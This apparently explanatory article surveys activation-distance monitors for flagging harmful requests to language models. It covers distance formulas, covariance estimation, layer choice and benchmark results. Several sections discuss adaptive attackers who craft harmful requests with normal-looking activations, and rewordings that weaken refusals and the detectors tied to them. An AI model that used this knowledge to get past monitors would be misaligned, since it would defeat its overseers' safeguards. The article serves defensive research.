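# Activation-distance monitors for harmful requests and how they fare against adaptive attackers

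## What an activation-distance monitor does

An activation-distance monitor detects unusual requests to a language model. As the model processes a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The monitor compares these with activations that the operator recorded earlier from ordinary requests, and it flags the new request if its activations are too far from the recorded ones. The operator hopes that harmful requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, will be among those flagged. This is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the branch of machine learning that looks for inputs from a different source than a system's reference data.

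Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, an account of Google DeepMind's work on misuse, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue that this training is not robust enough on its own. This is why developers are interested in monitors, which check requests while the model is in use.

### From a request to activations

A language model first splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design of large language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer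 Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Attention, one component of each layer, moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can depend on an earlier "river".

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token position. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,880 numbers for the larger of the two open models. A request of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,600 activations, or about ten million numbers, before the model starts its answer.

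Most token positions are poor places to look, because attention runs only backwards along the text and the activation at a token cannot reflect anything that comes after it. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares two positions near the end of the prompt. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, the earliest point at which the model has processed the whole request. The second is the last of the fixed formatting tokens that chat software wraps around every request. It comes directly before the reply, and the model computes the reply's first word from the final layer's activation there. Both activations exist before the user sees any output, so a monitor that reads them can stop an exchange before it yields anything, but it has to judge the request without seeing the answer.

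### The monitor's steps

The operator first collects a reference set of ordinary requests, which defines what counts as normal. The set has no standard size. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, used 200 everyday instructions from a public collection. If the set leaves out some legitimate requests, such as those in a minority language or about a specialist trade, the monitor may later score them as unusual.

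Next, the operator runs these requests through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token. The operator finds the best layer by trial, which can introduce harmful examples into a method meant to work without them. Llorente-Saguer fitted the detector to safe prompts alone but picked the layer that best separated harmful prompts from safe ones. This probably made little difference, since neighbouring layers gave similar results.

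The monitor then summarizes the recorded activations, often by their mean and how widely they spread in each direction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Anthropic that used this summary, with requests for ordinary help as the reference set. A monitor can instead keep all the recorded activations and look up the nearest ones each time. Llorente-Saguer uses a more compact summary, which consists of the single direction along which the safe activations vary most and the average and spread of the angles they make with it. An angle far above or below the average counts as abnormal.

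When a new request arrives, the monitor takes the request's activation from the same layer and position and computes a score that grows with its distance from the reference set. This adds little computation because the model already computes the activation to process the request. On a laptop graphics card, Llorente-Saguer measured 0.43 milliseconds for the scoring step, compared with about 21 milliseconds for a small model to process the prompt.

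The monitor flags a request when its score exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The operator can set this threshold using only ordinary requests that were not in the reference set, for instance so that only one in a hundred of them is flagged. Estimating how many harmful requests will be flagged requires harmful examples to test on.

The operator can block a flagged request, pass it to a person or a stronger detector for review, or let it through and log it for later study. The milder the response, the more mistaken flags the operator can tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a first detector that used little compute sent roughly a tenth of traffic to a more accurate second one. The first detector, which was not a distance monitor, could flag requests fairly readily because a flag led to a second check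 rather than a refusal.

### Probes, text classifiers and refusals

Three other safeguards do a similar job, and it is easy to confuse them with a distance monitor.

A probe uses the same activations but learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a larger one, a six-layer network that takes the 4,096 numbers of the last token's activation in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its training examples come from a collection of 261,000 labelled prompts. With labels, a probe can learn which differences between requests relate to harm and ignore the rest. A distance monitor only measures how far a request departs from the reference set, whether the cause is an odd dialect or a plan for a poisoning. A probe's training, however,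 gives no assurance that it will detect harms that look unlike the labelled ones.

A text classifier works on the words. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Such classifiers can be accurate, but they have to process the whole text again. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe adds almost nothing. An activation-distance monitor offers the same saving.

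An activation-distance monitor saves computation by reusing the protected model's activations, not by measuring distance. The detector in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) also flags requests that lie far from safe ones, but it computes the distances using the outputs of three separate text encoders (models that turn a passage into a single vector) instead of the protected model's activations.

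The model can also refuse harmful requests itself. This needs no extra equipment, but refusal is part of the behaviour that a monitor should back up. Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models on requests reworded so that harmful ones looked milder and harmless ones more alarming. The typical model refused only 32% of the harmful requests, along with 4.5% of the harmless ones.

Some evidence suggests that a model's activations carry information about whether a request is harmful, beyond whether the model is about to refuse it. This matters because a monitor that detected only the coming refusal would fail wherever the refusal failed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in an open OpenAI model, the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests is almost perpendicular to the direction that tracks refusal. Llorente-Saguer tested versions of two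 small models that had been edited to remove the ability to refuse. The distance score identified harmful prompts about as well as it had before the edit.

Results from Mishra and colleagues still give reason for caution. A detector reading the activations just before the reply caught 44% of the harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same number of false alarms. But it largely followed each model's decision whether to refuse, so wording that weakens the refusal would tend to weaken the detector too. A detector reading the activations at the end of the instruction was mostly independent of that decision but caught only 23%. Both detectors were trained on examples of harmful and harmless requests, so the figures do not carry over directly to distance monitors, although the choice of position matters for both kinds of monitor.

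### Why start from normal use

Probes and text classifiers depend on someone anticipating the harm. Ganguly and colleagues call this a cat-and-mouse game, in which defenders must keep adding examples because an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the training data missed. They propose modelling acceptable use instead and treating any large departure from it as suspect. Fitting such a detector requires no harmful examples and no assumptions about what an attack will look like, so in principle it could catch a harm that nobody has listed.

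Bai and colleagues made much the same case four years earlier. They also noted the drawback, which is lower performance on the specific harms one has examples of.

The argument rests on two premises: that ordinary requests lie close to the reference set, and that harmful ones do not. Ganguly and colleagues treat the second as nearly true by definition, because they hold that hostile prompts must depart from natural language to work. That is plausible for prompts padded with gibberish, but much less obvious for a fluent, polite question with a harmful purpose. Only experiments can settle whether such a question produces unusual activations.

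### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a monitor gives five harmless requests scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four harmful requests scores of 4, 6, 7 and 9. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags.

| Monitor flags scores above | Recall | False positive rate |
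|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Recall and the false positive rate each mean little without the other, since a monitor can reach perfect recall by flagging every request.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Google's teaching page *Classification* explains that the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a harmful request, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The nine requests form 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 16 of these pairs, so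 the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

AUROC can make a monitor look better than it would be in use, because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. Most traffic is harmless, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues' complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier version refused 0.38%, a rate they say limited its use. Many studies therefore also report performance at a single threshold. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, give the false positive rate at 95% recall, which is the share of safe prompts the detector flags when it is set to catch 95% of harmful ones.

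### When the sender knows about the monitor

All these measures depend on which harmful requests the testers use. These requests often come from published collections that were not written to get past the monitor under test. Mishra and colleagues state that they did not tune any of their reworded requests against the monitors.

Real misuse can involve jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. It can also involve adaptive attackers, who know or learn that a detector is in use and shape their inputs to get past it. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

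Adaptive attackers pose an especially direct problem for a distance monitor. The monitor doesn't need a list of harms because it flags any request whose activations look abnormal, so an attacker can try to evade it by writing a harmful request whose activations look normal. The question is whether the monitor can still detect such requests.

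## How distance from normal activations is measured

Whether an activation counts as normal depends on the monitor's formula for distance. Researchers use several formulas, which can differ on which of two requests is farther from normal. Most come from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, and were later applied to text.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the activation of the new request, $d$ is how many numbers it contains, and $\mu$ is the mean of the activations in the reference set.

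### Distance from the mean

The simplest measure is the squared Euclidean distance, the square of the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$D_E(x) = \|x-\mu\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i-\mu_i)^2$$

Euclidean distance gives changes of the same length the same score, whatever their direction. This is reasonable only if ordinary activations vary about equally in all directions. If they vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, the directions with wide variation dominate the score, and a small but very unusual change in a narrow direction barely affects it.

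The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $d \times d$ table computed from the reference set. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the activation, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. The squared distance is

$$D_M(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

The formula is easier to read in a different set of axes. Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the reference set varies without correlation. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$ and $a_i$ is how far $x$ lies from the mean in that direction, then

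$$D_M(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

A departure of one unit therefore adds 1 to the score in a direction with variance 1, and 100 in a direction with variance 0.01.

This correction often helps. Ganguly and colleagues compared the two measures on text-encoder outputs for safe and toxic texts and found an AUROC of 0.733 for Euclidean distance and 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance.

The Mahalanobis distance summarizes the reference set by its mean and covariance matrix. This summary is accurate if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which forms a single cloud that may be stretched but has no gaps. But if the reference set consists of programming questions and cooking questions that form two separate clusters, the mean falls in the empty space between them. A strange request that lands there gets a very low score.

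### A worked example

Take activations of only two numbers. In the reference set both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying out gives

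$$D_M(x_1,x_2) = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.6\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.36}$$

The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared Euclidean distance of 2. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1, for (1, 1) and 3.6/0.36, or 10, for (1, −1). If the reference set is Gaussian, about 57% of ordinary activations have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (1, 1), but only 0.7% have a larger one than (1, −1).

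Each number in (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from its mean, but the combination is rare. A monitor that checked each number separately would give the two points the same score. The Mahalanobis distance is larger for (1, −1) because it also accounts for how the two numbers usually vary together.

The difference comes from the reference set's variance along the two eigenvectors, which is 1.8 in the direction (1, 1) and only 0.2 in the direction (1, −1). Dividing the squared length of 2 by these variances gives squared Mahalanobis distances of about 1.1 and 10. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) expresses any squared Mahalanobis distance as the squared Euclidean distance times a stretch factor that depends only on direction. Here that factor is about 0.56 for (1, 1) and 5 for (1, −1).

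### Several means and a background distance

A reference set with several clusters calls for several means. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that most later work builds on. It uses one mean $\mu_k$ for each class $k$ of the classifier and takes the distance to the closest one:

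$$D_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_k \, (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ comes from each example's deviation from its own class mean. All classes share this matrix, so each class needs only enough examples to estimate a mean. The formula also works for text. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), for example, applies it to vectors that represent sentences.

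Lee and colleagues base their Gaussian assumption on the final layer of a standard neural network, which has exactly the form of the best classifier when each class is Gaussian and all classes share a covariance matrix. They infer that the network's activations might follow such a distribution, but other distributions lead to the same kind of classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested such activations for normality and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

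Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, identified another problem, which arises when unusual inputs resemble ordinary ones. They gave a network trained on 100 classes of small photographs new photographs from ten other classes. The new photographs differed from the familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked similar in the many remaining directions. Those remaining directions still added a large amount to every score, which made the difference hard to detect.

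Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

$$D_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k \left[ D_k(x) - D_0(x) \right]$$

Here $D_k$ is the distance to class $k$, and $D_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole reference set. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two terms nearly cancel. On the photographs, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The gain was larger on the task of spotting user requests that matched none of the known intents. With activations from BERT, an early language model, the AUROC on that task rose from 0.75 to 0.92.

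The advantage disappeared after Ren and colleagues trained BERT further to classify those intents, with both measures reaching about 0.98. They suggest that this training removes most of the directions that do not help distinguish the classes. In principle, subtracting the background can also make detection worse, because it cancels the evidence when an unusual request differs from normal ones only in directions that all classes share.

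The relative distance needs at least two classes. With only one, $D_1$ and $D_0$ are identical and every request scores zero. Bai and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment at Anthropic, because requests for ordinary help do not fall into natural classes. They kept a single mean and subtracted a different background, the distance under a matrix $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ that keeps the variances and sets all the correlations to zero:

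$$D_{\text{simple}}(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu) - (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

They call this the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. In the two-number example, both variances are 1, so the subtracted term equals the squared Euclidean distance. The table adds a third point, (3, 3), which is far from the mean but follows the usual pattern.

| Point | Squared Euclidean | Squared Mahalanobis | Simplified relative |
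|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| (3, 3) | 18 | 10 | −8 |

Both terms average $d$ over the reference set, so its average score is zero. A positive score means that the numbers form a more unusual combination than their individual sizes would suggest, as they do in (1, −1), which has a high score.

The row for (3, 3) shows how the simplified relative score can mislead. Both numbers are three standard deviations from their means, and by Mahalanobis distance the point is as unusual as (1, −1). But its relative score is far below the average of the reference set, and the score keeps falling as a point moves farther out along the same line, so a monitor that flags only high scores would miss all such points.

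### Distance to individual examples

A monitor can avoid assumptions about the shape of the reference set by keeping every activation and measuring the distance to the nearest ones. Sun and colleagues first divide each activation by its own length, so that only its direction matters, and then compute

$$r_k(z) = \| z - z_{(k)} \|$$

where $z$ is the new activation after this step and $z_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. With two separate clusters, a point in the gap is far from every example and scores high, as it should.

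When activations were not divided by their length, Sun and colleagues' detector missed 61 percentage points more of the unusual images at the same false alarm rate. The ordinary images tended to have longer activations than the unusual ones, and two long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions.

Setting $k$ to 1 lets a single odd example in the reference set make everything near it look normal, while setting it larger than a genuine cluster makes every member of that cluster look strange. Sun and colleagues used 50 for a dataset with 10 classes and 1,000 for one with 1,000 classes and more than a million images. A random 1% of the larger dataset, with $k$ reduced to 10, worked about as well as the full set.

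Nearest-neighbour distance is less reliable when some kinds of ordinary request are rarer than others. Examples of a rare kind lie far apart in the reference set, so a new request of that kind is far from its neighbours even if it is legitimate. A single threshold therefore cannot suit both the dense and the sparse parts of the set.

The detector of Ganguly and colleagues, which works on text-encoder outputs, allows for such differences in density. It draws a ball around each reference text that just reaches the text's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The balls are small where texts are dense and large where they are sparse. For each new text the detector then computes four quantities:

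- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside at least one of the balls, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of balls that contain the new text, divided by $k$ times the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside a ball around the new text, where this ball reaches the new text's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other texts under test. It has nothing to do with recall in the sense of harmful requests caught.
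- Coverage is 1 if the ball around the new text contains any reference text, and 0 otherwise.

Three encoders produce twelve such numbers for each text. Another model, fitted only to the numbers from safe texts, then scores how unusual the twelve are as a combination.

Ganguly and colleagues say they aim to measure typicality rather than closeness to the mean. In a space with many dimensions, almost all ordinary points lie in a thin shell at some distance from the mean, which they confirmed on 10,000 safe texts. A text exactly at the mean would therefore be very unusual, but both Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would give it the lowest possible score.

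A single isolated reference text can distort precision, because its ball is very large and any new text inside it gets a precision of 1. Density reduces this problem by counting how many balls contain the text. Recall and coverage depend on which other texts the operator tests at the same time. A harmful prompt tested with similar ones has close neighbours, so its ball is small and contains few reference texts. The same prompt may have a much larger ball and look more normal when tested among varied everyday requests. Results from batches of only harmful prompts may therefore not carry over to real traffic.

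### Scores read from the output

Other detectors ignore the activations inside the network and use its final output. A classifier gives each class $c$ a number $\ell_c$, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, and a low value suggests that the input fits none of the classes. The energy score uses the same logits but does not convert them into probabilities:

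$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{\ell_c}$$

A higher energy is more suspicious. Energy and maximum softmax probability can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (2, −8, −8) both give a maximum probability above 0.999, but their energies are about −10 and −2. Only the energy reflects the second input's much weaker evidence for every class.

Both scores take little compute and need a reference set only to set a threshold. Their weakness, as Lee and colleagues point out, is that a classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. The classifier learns the boundaries between classes, so an input far from every boundary gets a high probability even if no training example is near it.

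Output scores suit language models even less well. A language model's classes are the possible next tokens, so a high maximum probability means that the next token is predictable, not that the request is ordinary. When a model is about to refuse a harmful request, for example, its first token may be very predictable because many refusals begin the same way.

### Estimating the covariance

The Mahalanobis distance depends on a covariance matrix that is hard to estimate. For the larger of OpenAI's two open models, which has 2,880 numbers per activation, this matrix has about 4.1 million distinct entries. The activations from a reference set of 200 requests, the size Llorente-Saguer used, vary in at most 199 directions. Their variance is zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 2,681, so the matrix has no inverse and the distance cannot be computed.

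The calculation is possible when there are more examples than dimensions, but it can still be inaccurate. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated points with 2,000 uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. They estimated the mean and covariance from 5,000 points. New points lay much farther from the mean than those 5,000, even though they came from the same source.

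This happens because the estimated variances are too large in some directions and too small in others. Random matrix theory predicts that they range from about 0.14 to 2.7 in this simulation, although every true variance is 1. The formula divides by these estimates, so the directions with underestimated variance inflate the score of any new point. With the correct matrix, a typical new point would have a squared distance of about 2,000. Maciejewski and colleagues found that an unusual point needed a squared distance of about 3,800 to stand out, or 2,500 when they used 20,000 points for the estimate. An operator who set the threshold on the reference set itself would therefore flag far too many ordinary requests.

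With too few reference examples, the detector can do no better than chance. In another of their simulations, also with 2,000 dimensions, the reference set had two classes of 1,000 points each, and the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was close to 0.5. A method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per class, the two methods performed almost equally well.

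One remedy is to estimate less. A diagonal matrix needs only one variance for each number, at the cost of ignoring correlations, so it would not separate (1, 1) from (1, −1). Shrinkage is a compromise. It mixes the estimated matrix with a simple one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar{\lambda}\, I$$

Here $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture raises the smallest variances, lowers the largest, and has an inverse whenever $\alpha$ is above zero. In the two-number example, $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the squared distance of (1, 1) from 1.1 to about 1.4 and lowers that of (1, −1) from 10 to about 3.3. At $\alpha = 1$ both are 2, and the measure is a rescaled Euclidean distance.

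$\alpha$ matters most in directions where the reference set has no variance. There the mixture assigns a variance of $\alpha\bar{\lambda}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to any departure. A harmful request may well depart in those directions, but so may an ordinary request on a topic that the reference set lacks. An operator can choose $\alpha$ without harmful examples by finding the value that makes the fitted Gaussian best predict ordinary requests held out of the reference set, but that value may not be the best one for detecting harmful requests.

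Maciejewski and colleagues compared four measures on two image classifiers: Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class, with a shared matrix, and with a diagonal matrix, and plain Euclidean distance. None was best on every test, and the simpler measures sometimes beat the full Mahalanobis distance. Correcting for correlations helps only if the reference set is large enough to measure them.

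### Layer, position and averaging

The operator also has to decide which layer's activations to measure. With image classifiers, researchers usually use the layer just before the final classification, where examples of the same class lie close together. A language model has no such layer. Its last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, which may have little to do with what makes a request unusual. Bai and colleagues found that middle layers worked best in their large models, such as layer 32 of 64 in a 52-billion-parameter model.

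Combining scores from several layers can work better than choosing one layer. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested whether its activations could be used to detect photographs of house numbers. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the animal and vehicle photographs, the last layer's score detected 54.5% of the house numbers, while a weighted sum of the scores from all layers detected 91.5%. They learned the weights from validation examples that included abnormal inputs, which an operator who wants to avoid relying on labelled harmful requests may not have. An operator can instead rescale the layers' scores to have the same average and spread on ordinary requests and then add them, although this gives uninformative layers the same weight as useful ones.

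The main rule for token position is to use the same one for every request. Activations at the last word of an instruction can differ greatly from those at the formatting tokens after it, whatever the request is about. Mixing positions in the reference set therefore increases its variance, which makes real departures look small.

Averaging the activations over all tokens avoids relying on a single position and evens out the effects of individual words, but it also dilutes brief anomalies. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token request depart sharply from normal, the average moves by only 1% of that departure. The average of a few tokens also varies more than the average of many, so short requests tend to score as unusual regardless of their content.

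The operator can also score every token and keep the highest score. This picks up brief departures from normal activations, but a long request is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. The operator would therefore have to set the threshold for whole requests rather than single tokens, and perhaps separately for requests of different lengths.

### Why the best measure varies between models

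Comparisons of these measures give conflicting results. The table shows the percentage of out-of-distribution images that each measure missed when its threshold flagged 5% of ordinary images. Both studies took their ordinary images from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The first two columns are for networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, and the last two columns come from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025).

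| Measure | ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues | ResNet-50, Müller and Hein | Average of 44 models, Müller and Hein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.0 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| Energy | 58.4 | 95.9 | 53.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 54.7 | 67.8 | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis, one mean per class | 87.4 | 49.5 | 42.5 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour distance is clearly better than Mahalanobis distance, but in Müller and Hein's results Mahalanobis distance does better. The studies used different test images and differently trained versions of the network, so the architecture alone does not determine which measure works best.

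Müller and Hein trace much of the variation to the lengths of the activations. Under the Gaussian assumption, activations from the same class should have nearly equal lengths. In some models the lengths varied widely, and the Mahalanobis score rose with length whether an image was ordinary or not. Unusual images with short activations therefore passed as normal. To check that length was the cause, they lengthened the activations of unusual images, which made the images easier to detect, and shortened them, which made the images harder to detect. Some of the undetected images were very simple, such as plain black ones.

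Their remedy was to divide every activation by its length before estimating the means and covariance, a step Sun and colleagues had found essential for nearest neighbours. This cut the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, the lowest of any method they tested, and helped in 41 of the 44 models. In two of the three exceptions, activation lengths were already close to what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

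Janiak and colleagues generalize this division by dividing each activation by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so that 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 removes length entirely. The best value varied widely between models and test sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. They also devised a way to choose $\beta$ from ordinary images alone. This lowered the average miss rate across twelve models only slightly, to 35.3%, compared with 37.2% for unchanged activations and 36.0% with length removed.

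Results varied much more between models, from about 25% to 46% with the same unmodified Mahalanobis distance. A model's accuracy at classifying images was a poor predictor of how well the distance worked. Ren and colleagues had found the useful information in the directions of largest variance, but in one model that Janiak and colleagues examined, most of it lay in directions of small variance. Discarding those directions to make the covariance easier to estimate would have removed most of that information.

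Janiak and colleagues found two properties of ordinary activations whose product tracked detection performance across models. The first is the number of directions in which activations vary within a small neighbourhood, and the second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Detection was better in models with a lower product, so a developer could in principle compare models without any unusual examples. However, Janiak and colleagues showed this only for image models, and the second property requires labelled classes, which a reference set of everyday requests usually lacks.

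## How well distance separates harmful requests from ordinary ones

Researchers have mostly tested distance-based detectors on harmful requests whose writers were not trying to evade detection. The results range from near-perfect separation to worse than chance, and the choice of test data explains much of the difference.

### An early test at Anthropic

In their 2022 experiment, Bai and colleagues used two sets of conversations between crowdworkers and a chatbot. In one set, the workers asked for help with everyday text tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery. The researchers used part of the first set as the reference set and scored new prompts of both kinds against it.

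The best AUROC was about 0.85, in the middle layers of a 52-billion-parameter model. Smaller models did worse. An AUROC of 0.85 means that when a random harmful prompt is paired with a random harmless one, the harmless prompt gets the higher score about 15% of the time.

Bai and colleagues then gave the detector ten harmful prompts as examples of what to flag, a technique called outlier exposure. This raised the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model to 0.94. A model with only 13 million parameters reached 0.86 with ten examples, so the examples made up for a 4,000-fold difference in size. But they came from the same collection as the harmful test prompts, so the gain does not show that the detector would recognize a new kind of harm.

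The two sets of conversations also differed in more than harmfulness. People who want a document edited and people who want to provoke a chatbot probably write about different topics and in a different tone. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects anything unlike a request for ordinary help, not only harmful prompts.

### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Suppose a monitor's reference set consists of everyday requests in English. An ideal distance monitor would treat the following requests like this:

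| Kind of request | Example | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | A request in English for a pancake recipe | Lets it through, correctly |
| Unusual and harmless | The same request in Swahili | Flags it, wrongly |
| Unusual and harmful | A request for a scam email inside a long, bizarre role-play | Flags it, correctly |
| Ordinary-looking and harmful | A polite request for a delivery notice that asks for the reader's card number | Lets it through, wrongly |

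Even a perfect measure of unusualness makes both of these mistakes. How often they occur depends on the traffic and on the reference set.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that combines Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. With its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the monitor flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations that had been machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them.

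After Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, the monitor flagged only 7.6% of other harmless Swahili conversations, and its average recall on harmful conversations did not change. But an operator can only add examples after noticing which kind of request is missing, and each missing language, profession or file format may need its own. The added examples presumably also make harmful requests in Swahili look more normal, but the researchers did not test this.

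### Toxic language and harmful requests

Harmful requests that look ordinary are a larger problem, as the results for *Trust The Typical* show. This detector, by Ganguly and colleagues, works on text-encoder outputs and uses a reference set of about 40,000 safe texts from public collections of instructions and conversations. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the better of its two versions reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.99.

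It performed worse on collections of harmful requests. The table gives the AUROC on each collection for the better version and for two simpler measures that Ganguly and colleagues applied to text-encoder outputs.

| Collection | *Trust The Typical* | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
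| HarmBench | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| BeaverTails | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| XSTest | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the harmful requests tended to look more normal than the harmless ones. On MaliciousInstruct, Mahalanobis distance gave the harmless text the higher score in 78% of pairs, probably because many of the harmful requests are short, clear instructions, while the harmless texts included long and varied conversations. A monitor using this score would often flag long, harmless conversations before short, plainly harmful requests.

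The full method does much better than the simple distances, but part of its advantage comes from recall and coverage, the two of its four quantities that depend on the other texts being tested. In four comparisons, the method's error rate was below 2% with all four quantities, but between 21% and 35% with only precision and density. Harmful prompts in these tests appeared alongside many others from the same collection, which would rarely happen in real traffic.

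Ganguly and colleagues define this error rate as the share of safe prompts that the detector flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but judging from their figures, it appears to be the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 250 safe and 46 harmful prompts, the rate was 4.35%, which equals 2 of the 46 harmful prompts but does not match any whole number of the 250 safe ones. Their results for a test with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful prompts follow the same pattern. If the rate does measure misses, the better version of the detector missed 16% of the requests in AdvBench and between 45% and 81% in the other five collections.

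Some of the strongest results may also reflect topic rather than harm. The AUROC was above 0.99 for harmful prompts about programming and about human resources. But the harmless prompts came from the general collections, so a detector that flagged unfamiliar subjects would also have scored well. A fairer test would compare harmful programming requests with harmless programming requests.

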